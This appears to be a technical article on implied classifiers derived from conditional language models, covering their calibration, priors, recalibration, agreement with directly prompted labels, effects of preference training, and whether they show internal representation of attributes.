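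A likely reason is that taking the mean divides the summed log-probabilities by three to five. Temperature scaling divided Mistral-Instruct's summed scores by 2.2 to 4.6 but BioMistral's by only 1.25 to 1.67, so the mean suited Mistral-Instruct and flattened BioMistral's probabilities too much. Rasmussen and Qin point out that they didn't test this explanation by also fitting temperatures to the mean scores. For an implied classifier, the mean divides by the length of the whole text, so the choice between sum and mean could matter far more.

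### Wrong priors and missing codes

Even an accurate log-likelihood ratio gives a misleading posterior if the prior is wrong. Suppose a toxicity classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which half the comments are toxic, and it gives a comment a 90% chance of being toxic. On a site where 2% of comments are toxic, the probability is only 16%, so if the site automatically deleted comments like this one, about five in six deletions would be mistakes.

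The 16% figure assumes that only the share of toxic comments differs between the test set and the site. If people on the site are abusive in a different way, with different slang or more sarcasm, the text probabilities will be wrong too.

Texts that fit none of the codes, like the soup recipe in the toxicity example, can get even more extreme posteriors. Suppose a model trained on English film reviews gives a 300-token Spanish review a log-probability of −3,000 under "positive" and −3,015 under "negative". The review fits both codes very poorly, but the 15-nat difference makes the odds 3.3 million to 1 for "positive".

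One remedy is to add a code for "other" texts and train it on a broad mixture that includes Spanish. If the review has a log-probability of −1,200 under that code, "other" gets nearly all the posterior probability, even with a prior of 1%. This works only if the model fits the mixture reasonably well. Otherwise "other" could get too much probability on texts that belong elsewhere, as UniLID's poorly fitted languages did.

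### Unfinished texts

An unfinished comment that is harmless so far can still turn abusive in the next sentence. Its posterior probability of "clean" should therefore be lower than if the same comment were followed by an end marker.

Krause and colleagues found that an early version of GeDi's detoxifier sometimes produced very short texts that broke off in mid-sentence. They suspected that the guide favoured ending the text because a finished text could no longer become toxic.

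GeDi's weighting turns a modest preference for stopping into a strong one. Suppose the posterior for "clean" is 0.6 if the text ends now and 0.5 if it continues with a neutral word. GeDi raises these posteriors to the power $\omega$, which was 30 in that version, so the end marker's weight increases by a factor of $(0.6/0.5)^{30}$, or about 240, relative to the neutral word's. With exact probabilities and $\omega=1$, the factor would be 1.2, and stopping slightly more often would be correct because clean comments would be a little more likely to end there.

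Krause and colleagues fixed the problem by manually setting the class bias for "clean" to 2. This adds 2 to the log-odds, which is equivalent to a prior of 88% for "clean". The two posteriors in the example become 0.92 and 0.88, and the end marker's advantage drops from a factor of 240 to about 3.4.

The bias also raised the posterior of every other token, so the threshold $\tau$, above which the filter always keeps a token, was raised from 0.8 to 0.97 to compensate. Without the bias, a posterior of 0.97 would be about 0.81, so the filter required almost the same evidence as before. The bias works as a practical setting for generation, but it doesn't estimate the share of clean comments, which was 50% in the training data.

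### Measured calibration

Kasa and colleagues also measured the calibration of their transformer classifiers. The encoder was well calibrated with any amount of training data. The masked language model came close only when data were plentiful.

The label-first model, which is the implied classifier, was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine datasets with 12 layers and little data. Kasa and colleagues therefore recommend it over the other generative methods when labelled data are scarce and the probabilities matter. The comparison doesn't show that the label-first model was better calibrated than the encoder. They couldn't measure the diffusion model's calibration in the same way because their version output yes-or-no answers instead of graded probabilities.

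When Kasa and colleagues enlarged their models from one layer to six and then 12, calibration stayed about the same or got worse, even where classification improved.

These results provide little evidence about long texts. In eight of the nine datasets, the average training text has at most 53 tokens, and in most of those eight it has fewer than 31. The ninth, IMDb, is a collection of film reviews that average 314 tokens. A tilt of 0.05 nats per token adds only 1.5 nats over 30 tokens, but it would add almost 16 nats over the average IMDb review.

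Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*, also study calibration, in the sense of choosing number ranges for storing a trained network at lower precision. They do not report whether the label probabilities match observed frequencies. At full precision, their generative classifier was slightly less accurate than the discriminative one on AG News (88.95% against 89.51%) and DBPedia (95.93% against 97.62%).

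Their experiments show that distorted token probabilities can easily harm an implied classifier. When they stored the networks with three bits per number and set the ranges using a random sample of texts, the generative classifier's accuracy fell by more than seven points. It fell by less than four when the sample contained equal numbers of texts from each class. The choice of sample affected the discriminative classifier much less.

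### Calibrated tokens and calibrated labels

A language model can be well calibrated at predicting the next token and still give badly calibrated label probabilities. In the spelling example, suppose a model gives British spelling a probability of 60% every time under "positive" and 40% every time under "negative". Those figures match the observed frequencies, so its predictions of spellings are perfectly calibrated. But the model doesn't account for writers being consistent in their spelling. After ten British spellings, its posterior for "positive" is 98% when it should be 60%.

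*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examines a related gap between tokens and meanings. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from language models and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. A model's confidence was the share of its answers in the largest group. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

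Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good results by an "easy win" in training. If a model is 70% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, making those answers less probable would lower its loss. Training should make this improvement if the model can readily predict, before it starts writing, which group its answer will fall into.

Calibrating an implied classifier would reduce the generative loss only slightly, because the code accounts for so little of that loss. If the classifier's posteriors are 99.995% but it is right only 84% of the time, correcting them would save about 0.006 nats per token on a 200-token text. The network would also have to make the correction while predicting one token at a time under a single code, without computing the probabilities under the other code. Good calibration on question answering is therefore weak evidence that an implied classifier's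 posteriors are calibrated.

### Repairing the probabilities

Anyone with a few hundred labelled texts can replace the assumed relation between evidence and probability with a measured one. The texts must be ones that the network has not trained on, since it may fit familiar texts too well under their own codes. For each text, compute the log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x)$ and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from this one number:

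$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\beta_0+\beta_1\Lambda(x)$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $\beta_1=1$, with $\beta_0$ equal to the log prior odds. A slope below 1 means the original posteriors were too extreme. In the earlier table, the correct slope for 200-token texts is 1/6. With that slope, 10 nats of evidence gives a posterior of 84% instead of 99.995%.

GeDi's learned scale and class biases have a similar form, except that the scale multiplies the average evidence per token instead of the total. Hybrid training fits these parameters to the same texts as the network, so the resulting probabilities still need to be checked on new texts.

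The intercept $\beta_0$ reflects how common each label is in the labelled sample. If the share of $a$ is $\pi_s$ in the sample and $\pi_d$ where people will use the classifier, the new intercept is

$$\beta_0'=\beta_0-\log\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}+\log\frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d}$$

*Discriminative classification with generative features* uses the same subtraction to separate the evidence from the proportion of each label in its training data. Suppose a regression trained on a balanced sample gives a comment an 84% chance of being toxic, and 2% of comments on the site are toxic. The adjusted probability is about 10%.

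Recalibration has worked for direct scoring. Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures to 200 examples and tested them on another 200, and the calibration error of the summed scores fell by a factor of 1.1 to 4.2. With so few examples, the smallest improvements could be due to chance.

The regression keeps the texts in the same order when its slope is positive, so it can't fix a classifier that ranks toxic comments below polite ones. Accuracy or log loss is therefore worth measuring as well as calibration error.

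A single slope may also be wrong for some text lengths. The slope of 1/6 from the 200-token texts would give the 10-token text in the table 52% instead of 60%, and the 2,000-token text almost 100% instead of 88%. Plotting predicted probabilities against observed frequencies separately for short, medium and long texts would reveal such errors. With enough labels, one can fit a separate regression for each range of lengths, or add $\Lambda(x)/n$ as a second input so that the fit determines how much weight to give the total and the average.

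The same check needs to be run separately for each group of writers. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 comments an 80% chance of being toxic. If 900 are in standard English and 82% of those are toxic, while 100 are in a minority dialect and 62% of those are toxic, then 80% are toxic overall. The classifier looks calibrated, but it overestimates the rate of toxicity in the dialect comments by 18 points. The check also depends on the labels being right. If annotators mistake the dialect for abuse, a regression fitted to their labels will reproduce the mistake.

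## Does the implied classifier agree with the label the model gives when asked?

The implied classifier and the model's direct answer usually favor the same label, but they can differ a lot in how strongly they favor it. Direct scoring appends a phrase such as "This comment is" to the text and takes the model's probability for each label as the next word. In an exact model, this score would equal the implied classifier's posterior, since $p(c)\,p(x\mid c)=p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$.

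Write $q(c\mid x)$ for the label probability that a network gives after the text, and $q(c)$ for the one it gives with no text. For any two codes, exact probabilities would satisfy

$$\log\frac{q(a\mid x)}{q(b\mid x)}-\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid a)}{p(x\mid b)}$$

The left side is how far the text moves the direct log-odds, and the right side is the log-likelihood ratio. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this equation, because it scores the two input strings separately. A flexible enough network with unlimited data in both orders would get both sides right, so they would match, but with finite data each side has its own errors.

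A network trained only on texts that begin with their labels never learns to predict a label after a text. In the label-first classifier that Li and colleagues built, a special token for each class replaces the start-of-text marker. That token is never the correct next token, so training can only lower its probability. One could still compare the probabilities of the "toxic" and "polite" tokens at the end of a comment, but training did nothing to make that comparison reflect the comment's class.

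### Moving the label to the end

Kasa and colleagues found that, with six or 12 layers and little data, label-last networks were generally less accurate than label-first ones and their results varied more between repeated runs. With a lot of data, the opposite was true. One plausible reason for the label-first advantage on little data is that a label-last network learns about the label from a single prediction per text, while in a label-first network the label can affect the prediction of every word. A label-first network has to run once per label, but these runs can be done in parallel, which removes most of the delay but not the extra computation.

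Damaged text affected the two orders differently. With 12 layers, the label-last network's F1 score fell by 10% when 46.7% of tokens were dropped, compared with 37.8% for the label-first network. When tokens were replaced with random ones, the same fall occurred at 22.2% for the label-last network and 28.9% for the label-first one. The six-layer networks showed the same pattern. Kasa and colleagues suggest that random tokens corrupt the context from which a label-last network predicts the label, while a label-first network scores the whole text and so is less affected by them. This explains at most part of the difference, since random tokens also corrupt the context for every later word in a label-first network.

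On CivilComments, Li and colleagues' label-last network, trained to predict both text and label, was 11.9 points more accurate overall than their label-first network, so the two must give different labels to at least 11.9% of the comments. The networks were trained separately, so the experiment shows that label position changes what a network learns, but it doesn't measure how far two scores from one network diverge.

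### One model scored in both directions

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the equation in the same model in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They used general-purpose models trained only to predict text, with ordinary sentences in place of control codes. In one example, the label is the author in "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the text is "I prefer reading social observers". They computed how much more probable the text is after one author's name than after another's. Then they put the text first and measured how much it changed the odds between the two authors.

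GPT-4o wrote the material. Each of the ten categories has at least five labels, 20 texts and three opening remarks, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. The slope below is the change in the direct log-odds per nat of log-likelihood ratio, so exact agreement would give a slope and a correlation of 1. Each cell gives results for a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
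|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

The two scores share information, and more of it in larger models, but the slope is below one half throughout. In the larger Qwen model, a text with 2 nats of evidence for Austen raises the direct log-odds by about 0.96 on average. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives Austen a probability of 88%, while the direct score gives 72%.

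Imran and colleagues call this under-updating, which assumes that the log-likelihood ratio is the correct size for the update. The ratio might instead be too large. Errors in token probabilities add up over a text, and the slope was lowest for the least probable texts, which are probably also the longest. Random error in the ratio would also flatten the slope. The experiment has no true labels to compare with, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

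The share of updates in the same direction understates the agreement, because some of the texts were meant to favour none of the labels, and for those the sign of a tiny difference means little. But the test does not penalise biased priors, because it subtracts the starting odds. A model could pass it perfectly and still pick "Jane Austen" too often when asked directly, just because the name is a common phrase. Min and colleagues corrected for this label bias.

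### Probabilities that chat models state

Newer chat models can reason in writing before they give a probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested five open models on 20 Questions with 40 possible animals. After each yes-or-no answer, the model rated how well each animal on its list fitted all the answers so far. These ratings, scaled to sum to one, are the model's direct posterior. Filbry and colleagues compared it with the posterior computed by Bayes' rule from the probability the model assigns to each individual answer given each animal.

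Without reasoning, the two posteriors were far apart after a few questions. Reasoning brought them much closer in all three models that support it, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Because the evidence was a series of yes-or-no answers, we can't infer whether the probability of a 200-word review agrees with a stated label. In an invented protein-classification task where the prompt supplied all the distributions, reasoning models also wrote out Bayes' rule and got the posterior almost exactly right.

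Another of their tests is closer to how an implied classifier works. They asked for probabilities of related future events and checked them against basic rules, such as that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must not add up to more than one. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. An implied classifier scores the text under each code in a separate run, without access to the others, so consistency within one conversation is weak evidence about the classifier.

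The mismatches can be systematic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the posteriors two models reported in judgements about men and women with posteriors calculated from the same models' stated priors and likelihoods. In three of the four comparisons, no reported posterior exceeded the calculated one. Human participants were also inconsistent, but their reported posteriors were too low for men and too high for women.

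Sometimes the error comes mostly from the prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins and found that they broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, but started from badly calibrated priors. Recalibration can easily correct this kind of error.

### Writing an answer and judging it

Researchers have also compared what a model generates with what it labels correct when asked. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) has a model write a response, such as a funnier version of a sentence, and asks the same model whether the response is correct. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, extended this to answers the model would be unlikely to write. They computed the log-odds of "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" and of "Yes" after "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?",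 then correlated the two over many such examples.

For Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.76 on categories like this one and 0.58 on synonyms. Much of this correlation arises because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Among correct answers only, the correlation fell to 0.55 on categories, 0.33 on synonyms, 0.19 on trivia questions and 0.06 on predicting the last word of a passage. One rephrasing of the category prompts lowered the overall correlation from 0.76 to 0.54. In one case, "fruit" was the most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

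Not all of these gaps are errors. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a generator has to divide its probability among all the correct answers, while a judge can accept every one of them. "Mammal" can be a fairly improbable continuation for a poodle because "dog" is also correct. This doesn't explain disagreement between an implied classifier and a direct label, because both give a distribution over the same short list of codes, and the two distributions would be identical if the model were exact.

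### Which score to believe

If both scores use the same prior and the same definition of each label, a disagreement therefore proves that at least one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence. Methods that followed a learned rule of thumb often did better on the final task than methods that were nearly Bayesian. The researchers' explanation is that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with, so combining them exactly preserved the errors.

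An implied classifier is a good example of coherence without accuracy. Bayesian beliefs must have the martingale property, meaning that today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts synthetic experiments in which modern language models violated it. An implied classifier can't violate it, as long as the average uses the classifier's own mixture of next-token predictions:

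$$\sum_{x_t}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,p(c\mid x_{<t},x_t)=\sum_{x_t}p(c\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)=p(c\mid x_{<t})$$

This holds even for an untrained network, whose classifications are worthless.

Training the two scores to agree doesn't make them accurate either. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma 2 so that its "Yes" probabilities ranked answers in the same order as its generation probabilities. On categories, the correlation between the two scores rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the model became slightly worse at telling true statements from false ones. On trivia questions, the correlation among correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers whose first token was among the model's 100 most probable fell from 89% to 45%.

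With two codes, people can find out which score is more accurate by labelling only the texts on which the scores disagree. Suppose the scores disagree on 100 of 1,000 comments. On the other 900, they are both right or both wrong, so those comments don't affect the comparison. Exactly one score is right on each of the 100. If the direct score is right on 70 of them and the implied score on 30, the direct score is more accurate by 40 comments in 1,000, or four percentage points. Measuring either score's overall accuracy would still require labels for a sample of the other 900.

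### What preference training changes

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly by training it to produce responses that people prefer. In the usual method, the model earns a reward $r$ for a good response and pays a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Aboulalaâ gives the ideal result, which for a request $c$ and a response $x$ is

$$\pi(x\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

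Here $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The original model's probabilities estimated how often people write a text in a given context. The tuned model multiplies that estimate by a factor that grows with how much people like the text as a response. A rambling, misspelt film review may be common on the web, but an assistant may almost never write one.

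The posterior that Bayes' rule gives from these probabilities assumes that the assistant writes all the texts. This would be the right calculation for inferring which of two requests led the assistant to write a review, but it uses the wrong distribution for a review written by a member of the public.

The formula also shows how much of the damage cancels. For two requests $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(x\mid a)}{\pi(x\mid b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid b)}+\frac{r(a,x)-r(b,x)}{\beta}-\log\frac{Z(a)}{Z(b)}$$

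The last term is the same for every text, so it acts like a wrong prior. A general preference for good spelling raises the reward equally under both requests, so it cancels out of the middle term, leaving only how much better the text satisfies one request than the other. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 0.5 adds 5 nats. A review with 2 nats of evidence for "positive" would go from 88% to 99.9%. The label might well be right, since people can tell whether a review is positive, but the percentage would no longer reflect how often such reviews are positive.

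Toxicity is a harder case because an assistant that refuses to write abuse puts nearly all its probability on refusals when someone requests a toxic comment. Real insults share the tiny remainder, and training put little pressure on their probabilities to be accurate.

Preference training affects the direct label too. Aboulalaâ notes that it makes models overconfident even about the next token, which fits the unreliable calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found. But people can reward a correct label, so this training can improve the direct answer's accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that tuning makes a model's judgements less well calibrated than its generation probabilities. This would explain why training generation to match judgement worked less well than training judgement to match generation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same difference appeared in Gemma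 2 and Llama 3.2 models that had not been tuned to follow instructions.

Imran and colleagues tested only untuned models, so it is still unclear how much preference training widens the gap between the two scores. Anyone who wants to invert a recent model's text probabilities has good reason to use the base version from before this training, if the developer has released it.

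## Does an implied classifier show that the model represents the attribute internally?

An implied classifier does not show that the model represents the attribute internally. The classifier depends only on the probabilities the model gives to texts, and very different internal processes can produce the same probabilities.

If a network's probabilities reliably sort film reviews into positive and negative, that doesn't show that the network represents the difference internally. We would assume that a person who sorted the reviews reliably had registered the difference, and the network looks like a similar case, but a simple counterexample shows why the inference fails.

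Suppose one team trains a language model only on positive reviews, and another team trains one only on negative reviews, both without control codes. A third person can then classify a new review by comparing its log-probability under the two models. With equal priors, the model that gives the review the higher log-probability indicates the more probable label. Such a classifier can work well. Yogatama and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each label and reached 90% accuracy on Yelp Binary.

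But neither model contains the contrast between positive and negative reviews. Deleting the negative model would not change the positive model's outputs, so nothing in the positive model can depend on how the two compare. The third person's script makes the comparison. If the script then uses the result, as GeDi's program does when it steers a text, the script as a whole, rather than either model, has a state that carries information about sentiment and affects later steps.

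The models may still have some internal states related to sentiment. Positive reviews contain complaints, and a model that distinguishes complaints from praise can better predict where a "but" will follow. The implied classifier would exist whether or not the positive model makes this distinction, so finding out would require looking inside the model.

### One network, two runs

A conditional language model uses one network for both codes, but the comparison between them happens outside the network. The program still scores a review in two separate runs, one with each code, and skipping one run would not change the probabilities from the other. The network therefore never computes the ratio that decides the label. It also never has to infer the code, because training supplies it.

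The shared LSTM that Yogatama and colleagues built shows how little a single network needs to do. The part that reads the text never receives the label. The label enters only at the output layer, where it adds an adjustment to each word's score before the scores become probabilities. Write $\delta_w$ for the adjustment that label $a$ gives to word $w$ minus the one that label $b$ gives it. This difference depends on the word and is the same in every context. The log ratio for the word $x_t$ is then

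$$\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},b)}=\delta_{x_t}-\log\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t},b)\,e^{\delta_w}$$

The last term, which keeps the probabilities under each label summing to one, changes with the context but is the same for every possible next word. So if "good" is stronger evidence for "positive" than "bad" is, it is stronger by the same margin after "very" and after "not". The classifier was still nearly as accurate as the one built from separate LSTMs.

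In the version that learned labels one after another, the frozen text-reading part was trained without labels. Only the adjustments differed between "positive" and "negative", and accuracy on Yelp Binary was 86.4%. This network contains a contrast between the labels, as a score for each word, but it doesn't need a state that tracks whether the review so far is positive.

A transformer with the code as its first token is less restricted, because it can combine the code with the text at every layer. It might track sentiment in detail, but we can't conclude that it does just because it uses the same parameters for both codes.

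### What a model without codes has to do

A model trained on the same mixture of reviews without codes has to infer which kind it is reading, as in the earlier Wikipedia and Reddit example. The probability of the next word is the sum, over all codes, of the probability of that code and that word together, so

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{past})=\sum_c p(c\mid\text{past})\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{past},c)$$

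For the review that opens with "A dull film", the posterior for "positive" was 0.14 with equal priors. Suppose the probability that "but" comes next is 0.30 in positive reviews, because they have to change direction after that opening, and 0.05 in negative ones. The correct probability of "but" without a code is then 0.14 × 0.30 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 0.085. A model that did not use the evidence in "dull" and weighted the two kinds of review equally would give "but" a probability of 0.175, about twice as much.

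Anyone who knows all three probabilities of "but" can also work backwards to the weight, which is (0.085 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 0.14. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, did this with a small transformer trained on pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. In half the training sequences, the second number of each pair was the first plus a fixed shift, wrapping round at 16. In the other half, the pairs came from an arbitrary one-to-one matching. After two pairs that fit the same shift, Bayes' rule gives the shift a probability of 15/16, because an arbitrary matching would produce the second pair only one time in 15.

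Dalal and colleagues calculated the network's "implicit" posterior from the probability it gave to the number that the shift predicts. This posterior is implicit in the same sense as an implied classifier, because they computed it from the outputs. The network's uncertainty about the next number differed from the exact value by 0.12 bits on average. When they renamed the 16 symbols at random in each sequence and listed the symbols' order at the start, this error rose to 1.28 bits, and the implicit posterior was off by 0.92 on average. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the symbols are called, so the network had learned something narrower than the rule. It handled the renaming in other tasks, where recognising the pattern took no arithmetic.

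Even perfect predictions would not show how the model computes them. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes transformers trained on sequences from "two biased coins", a mixture in which one coin produces the whole sequence. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time, coin B lands heads 20% of the time, and each is equally likely to be used. Every head multiplies the odds of coin A by four and every tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have appeared.

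| Heads minus tails | Posterior for coin A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

A program could make exactly right predictions by storing only the first and last columns, without ever calculating a posterior. It would still have to track the lead, which determines how probable each coin is. Exact prediction therefore requires that information in this case, but it doesn't require the program to apply Bayes' rule.

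*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a more general version of this argument. It describes each context by a list of numbers that determines the probabilities of everything that could follow, so contexts that make clearly different continuations likely must have different lists. An LSTM has to carry those differences forward in its memory, but a transformer has access to the earlier tokens and could recompute the relevant information at each position. In either case, the code matters only as far as it affects the rest of the text, so at the last word of a review, an exact model could leave the code quite uncertain without affecting any remaining prediction.

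Trained networks also predict imperfectly, and labels in the training texts can make a difference that the average loss doesn't show. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial texts from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained one network on the texts alone. For each of the others, they put labels in front of half the texts, giving one, three or all five of the choices. When tested without labels, the networks differed in next-token loss by at most 0.0005 at every position the paper lists.

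But with only five tokens of text, probes of the networks trained with three or five labels did little better than chance at identifying the grammar, while probes of the network trained without labels did clearly better. The gap had largely closed by 50 to 100 tokens. Given five tokens to continue, the network trained without labels produced a grammatical text 81% of the time, and the one trained with all five labels never did. Higuchi and colleagues left half the texts unlabelled, so their networks had some practice at inferring the grammar, which a network that always receives the code does not get.

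### Reasons to expect reusable features

There are still good reasons to think that many conditional language models represent attributes such as sentiment. A network with a fixed number of parameters can't store a separate adjustment for every context. The code "positive" makes different words likely after "the acting was" than after "I nearly walked". The network needs fewer parameters if it computes something general, such as whether a word would be praise at this point, and lets the code determine how probable praise is. Shared parameters make this easier, since the network can use what it learns about praise under one code when it is given the other.

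Success with codes not seen in training also suggests that the model represents the attribute internally. GeDi's guide could steer towards topics held out of its training, which a list of memorised adjustments for each topic could not do. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues similarly that language models are not look-up tables. A look-up table only retrieves stored answers, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. *Othello-GPT*, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when a quarter of the possible games were left out of its training data.

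Yetman regards a network's success on new inputs as strong evidence against a look-up table, though not as proof of representation. One objection is that the network might retrieve answers approximately, by grouping similar inputs. Yetman answers that such groups are themselves learned representations of features of the input.

Experiments on unlabelled sequences add some support. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that the correct posterior over the hidden states of an artificial process can be computed from a trained transformer's activations with a linear formula. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found nearly the same pattern in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, but not in untrained ones. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the activations of Llama 3.2, a general-purpose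 language model, reflected which distribution the numbers in its prompt came from.

These networks had to infer the hidden source because they were not given it. A conditional language model that started as an ordinary pre-trained model, as GeDi's guide did, could have learned such features before it was trained with codes. For a model trained with codes from the start, the evidence is less direct. In both cases, the reasons to expect a representation are the network's size, training and behaviour on new inputs. An implied classifier adds very little to these reasons, since the shared LSTM implies one too.

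### The requested code and the attribute of the text

Even if a network represents sentiment, it may represent the sentiment someone requested or the sentiment of the text so far. A control code specifies the requested sentiment, but a classifier needs a representation of the text's sentiment.

Philosophers similarly distinguish thetic representations, which are supposed to match the world, from telic ones, such as goals, which the world is supposed to be made to match. A mismatch with the world makes a thetic representation wrong but leaves a goal merely unfulfilled. Yetman limits his account to thetic representations.

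The network's states contain information about the requested code, whatever the text is like. In ordinary training, the code and the text nearly always agree, so a probe trained on those states may seem to detect toxicity when it is only detecting the code. Telling the two apart requires texts with the wrong code in front. If "polite" comes before "You people are hopeless", a state that represents the code should indicate "polite", while a state that represents the text's attribute should indicate "toxic". An implied classifier produces such mismatches every time it runs, because it scores each text under both codes.

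A conditional language model does have some reason to learn both. In the example with "A dull film", the high probability of "but" under "positive" depends on the code and also on the fact that "dull" is a criticism. The mixture identity still applies to anything the code leaves open:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{past},c)=\sum_z p(z\mid\text{past},c)\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{past},c,z)$$

Here $z$ could be whether the current sentence is praise or complaint. A network that tracks $z$ detects the sentiment of each sentence. It doesn't have to combine these into an estimate of whether the whole review is positive, because the code already specifies that.

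GeDi's results on held-out topics are mainly evidence about how the guide model responds to a topic name in its input. When the model received "sports", a topic it had never trained on, it made words about sport more probable. This shows that the network can get from the name of a topic to suitable vocabulary. It doesn't show whether the network would recognize that an article is about sport when the input doesn't name the topic.

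### Criteria for representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation, which would make the answer trivially yes. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter standard, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

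- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding presents these as building blocks that different theories can develop further, and describes a test for each. To test for information, researchers train a probe. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information they share is

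$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, $H(Z)$ is 0.693 nats, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 nats on new reviews shows that the activations carry at least 0.49 nats about sentiment.

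This criterion is easy to meet because a review's words already carry information about its sentiment, and so does any state that preserves those words.

Testing whether the network uses the information is harder, because nobody knows how the rest of the network reads it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network, but only plausible ones, which might have to be linear and no larger than necessary. Researchers then alter the activations so that these probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give about the same predictions as before. If the network used the information, its output should get worse in a way that relates to the property. Suppose a network gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If removing information about number changes this to 50% each, the network was probably using it. A switch to "was"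 would also make the output worse, but that change has nothing to do with singular and plural.

Researchers test for misrepresentation by making the opposite change. They find an input on which the network fails, alter the activations so that the probes give the right answer, and check whether the output improves.

Yetman's own account has four conditions for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He does not require that the state can misrepresent, arguing that success and failure also depend on how a system uses a representation. For example, a driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the misrepresentation criterion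 redundant for its purposes. Yetman also wants the same representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map explains many journeys, whereas for Harding a state represents a property relative to one task.

Whether an implied classifier shows that the model represents the attribute internally depends largely on the choice of system and task. In the example of the two separate review models, if the system is the positive model and the task is predicting the next token, the log-likelihood ratio fails the test of use because it doesn't exist anywhere in that model. If the system is the script together with both models and the task is classification, the ratio passes, because it carries information about sentiment, the script uses it to choose a label, and it can be wrong.

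The same holds for a single conditional model. The ratio of probabilities from its two runs is computed outside the network, so it can't be an internal representation. A state within one run might still be one, such as a state that registers criticism and makes "but" more probable. The two separate models might also contain such states, so using one model instead of two makes an internal representation more plausible but doesn't show whether one exists.

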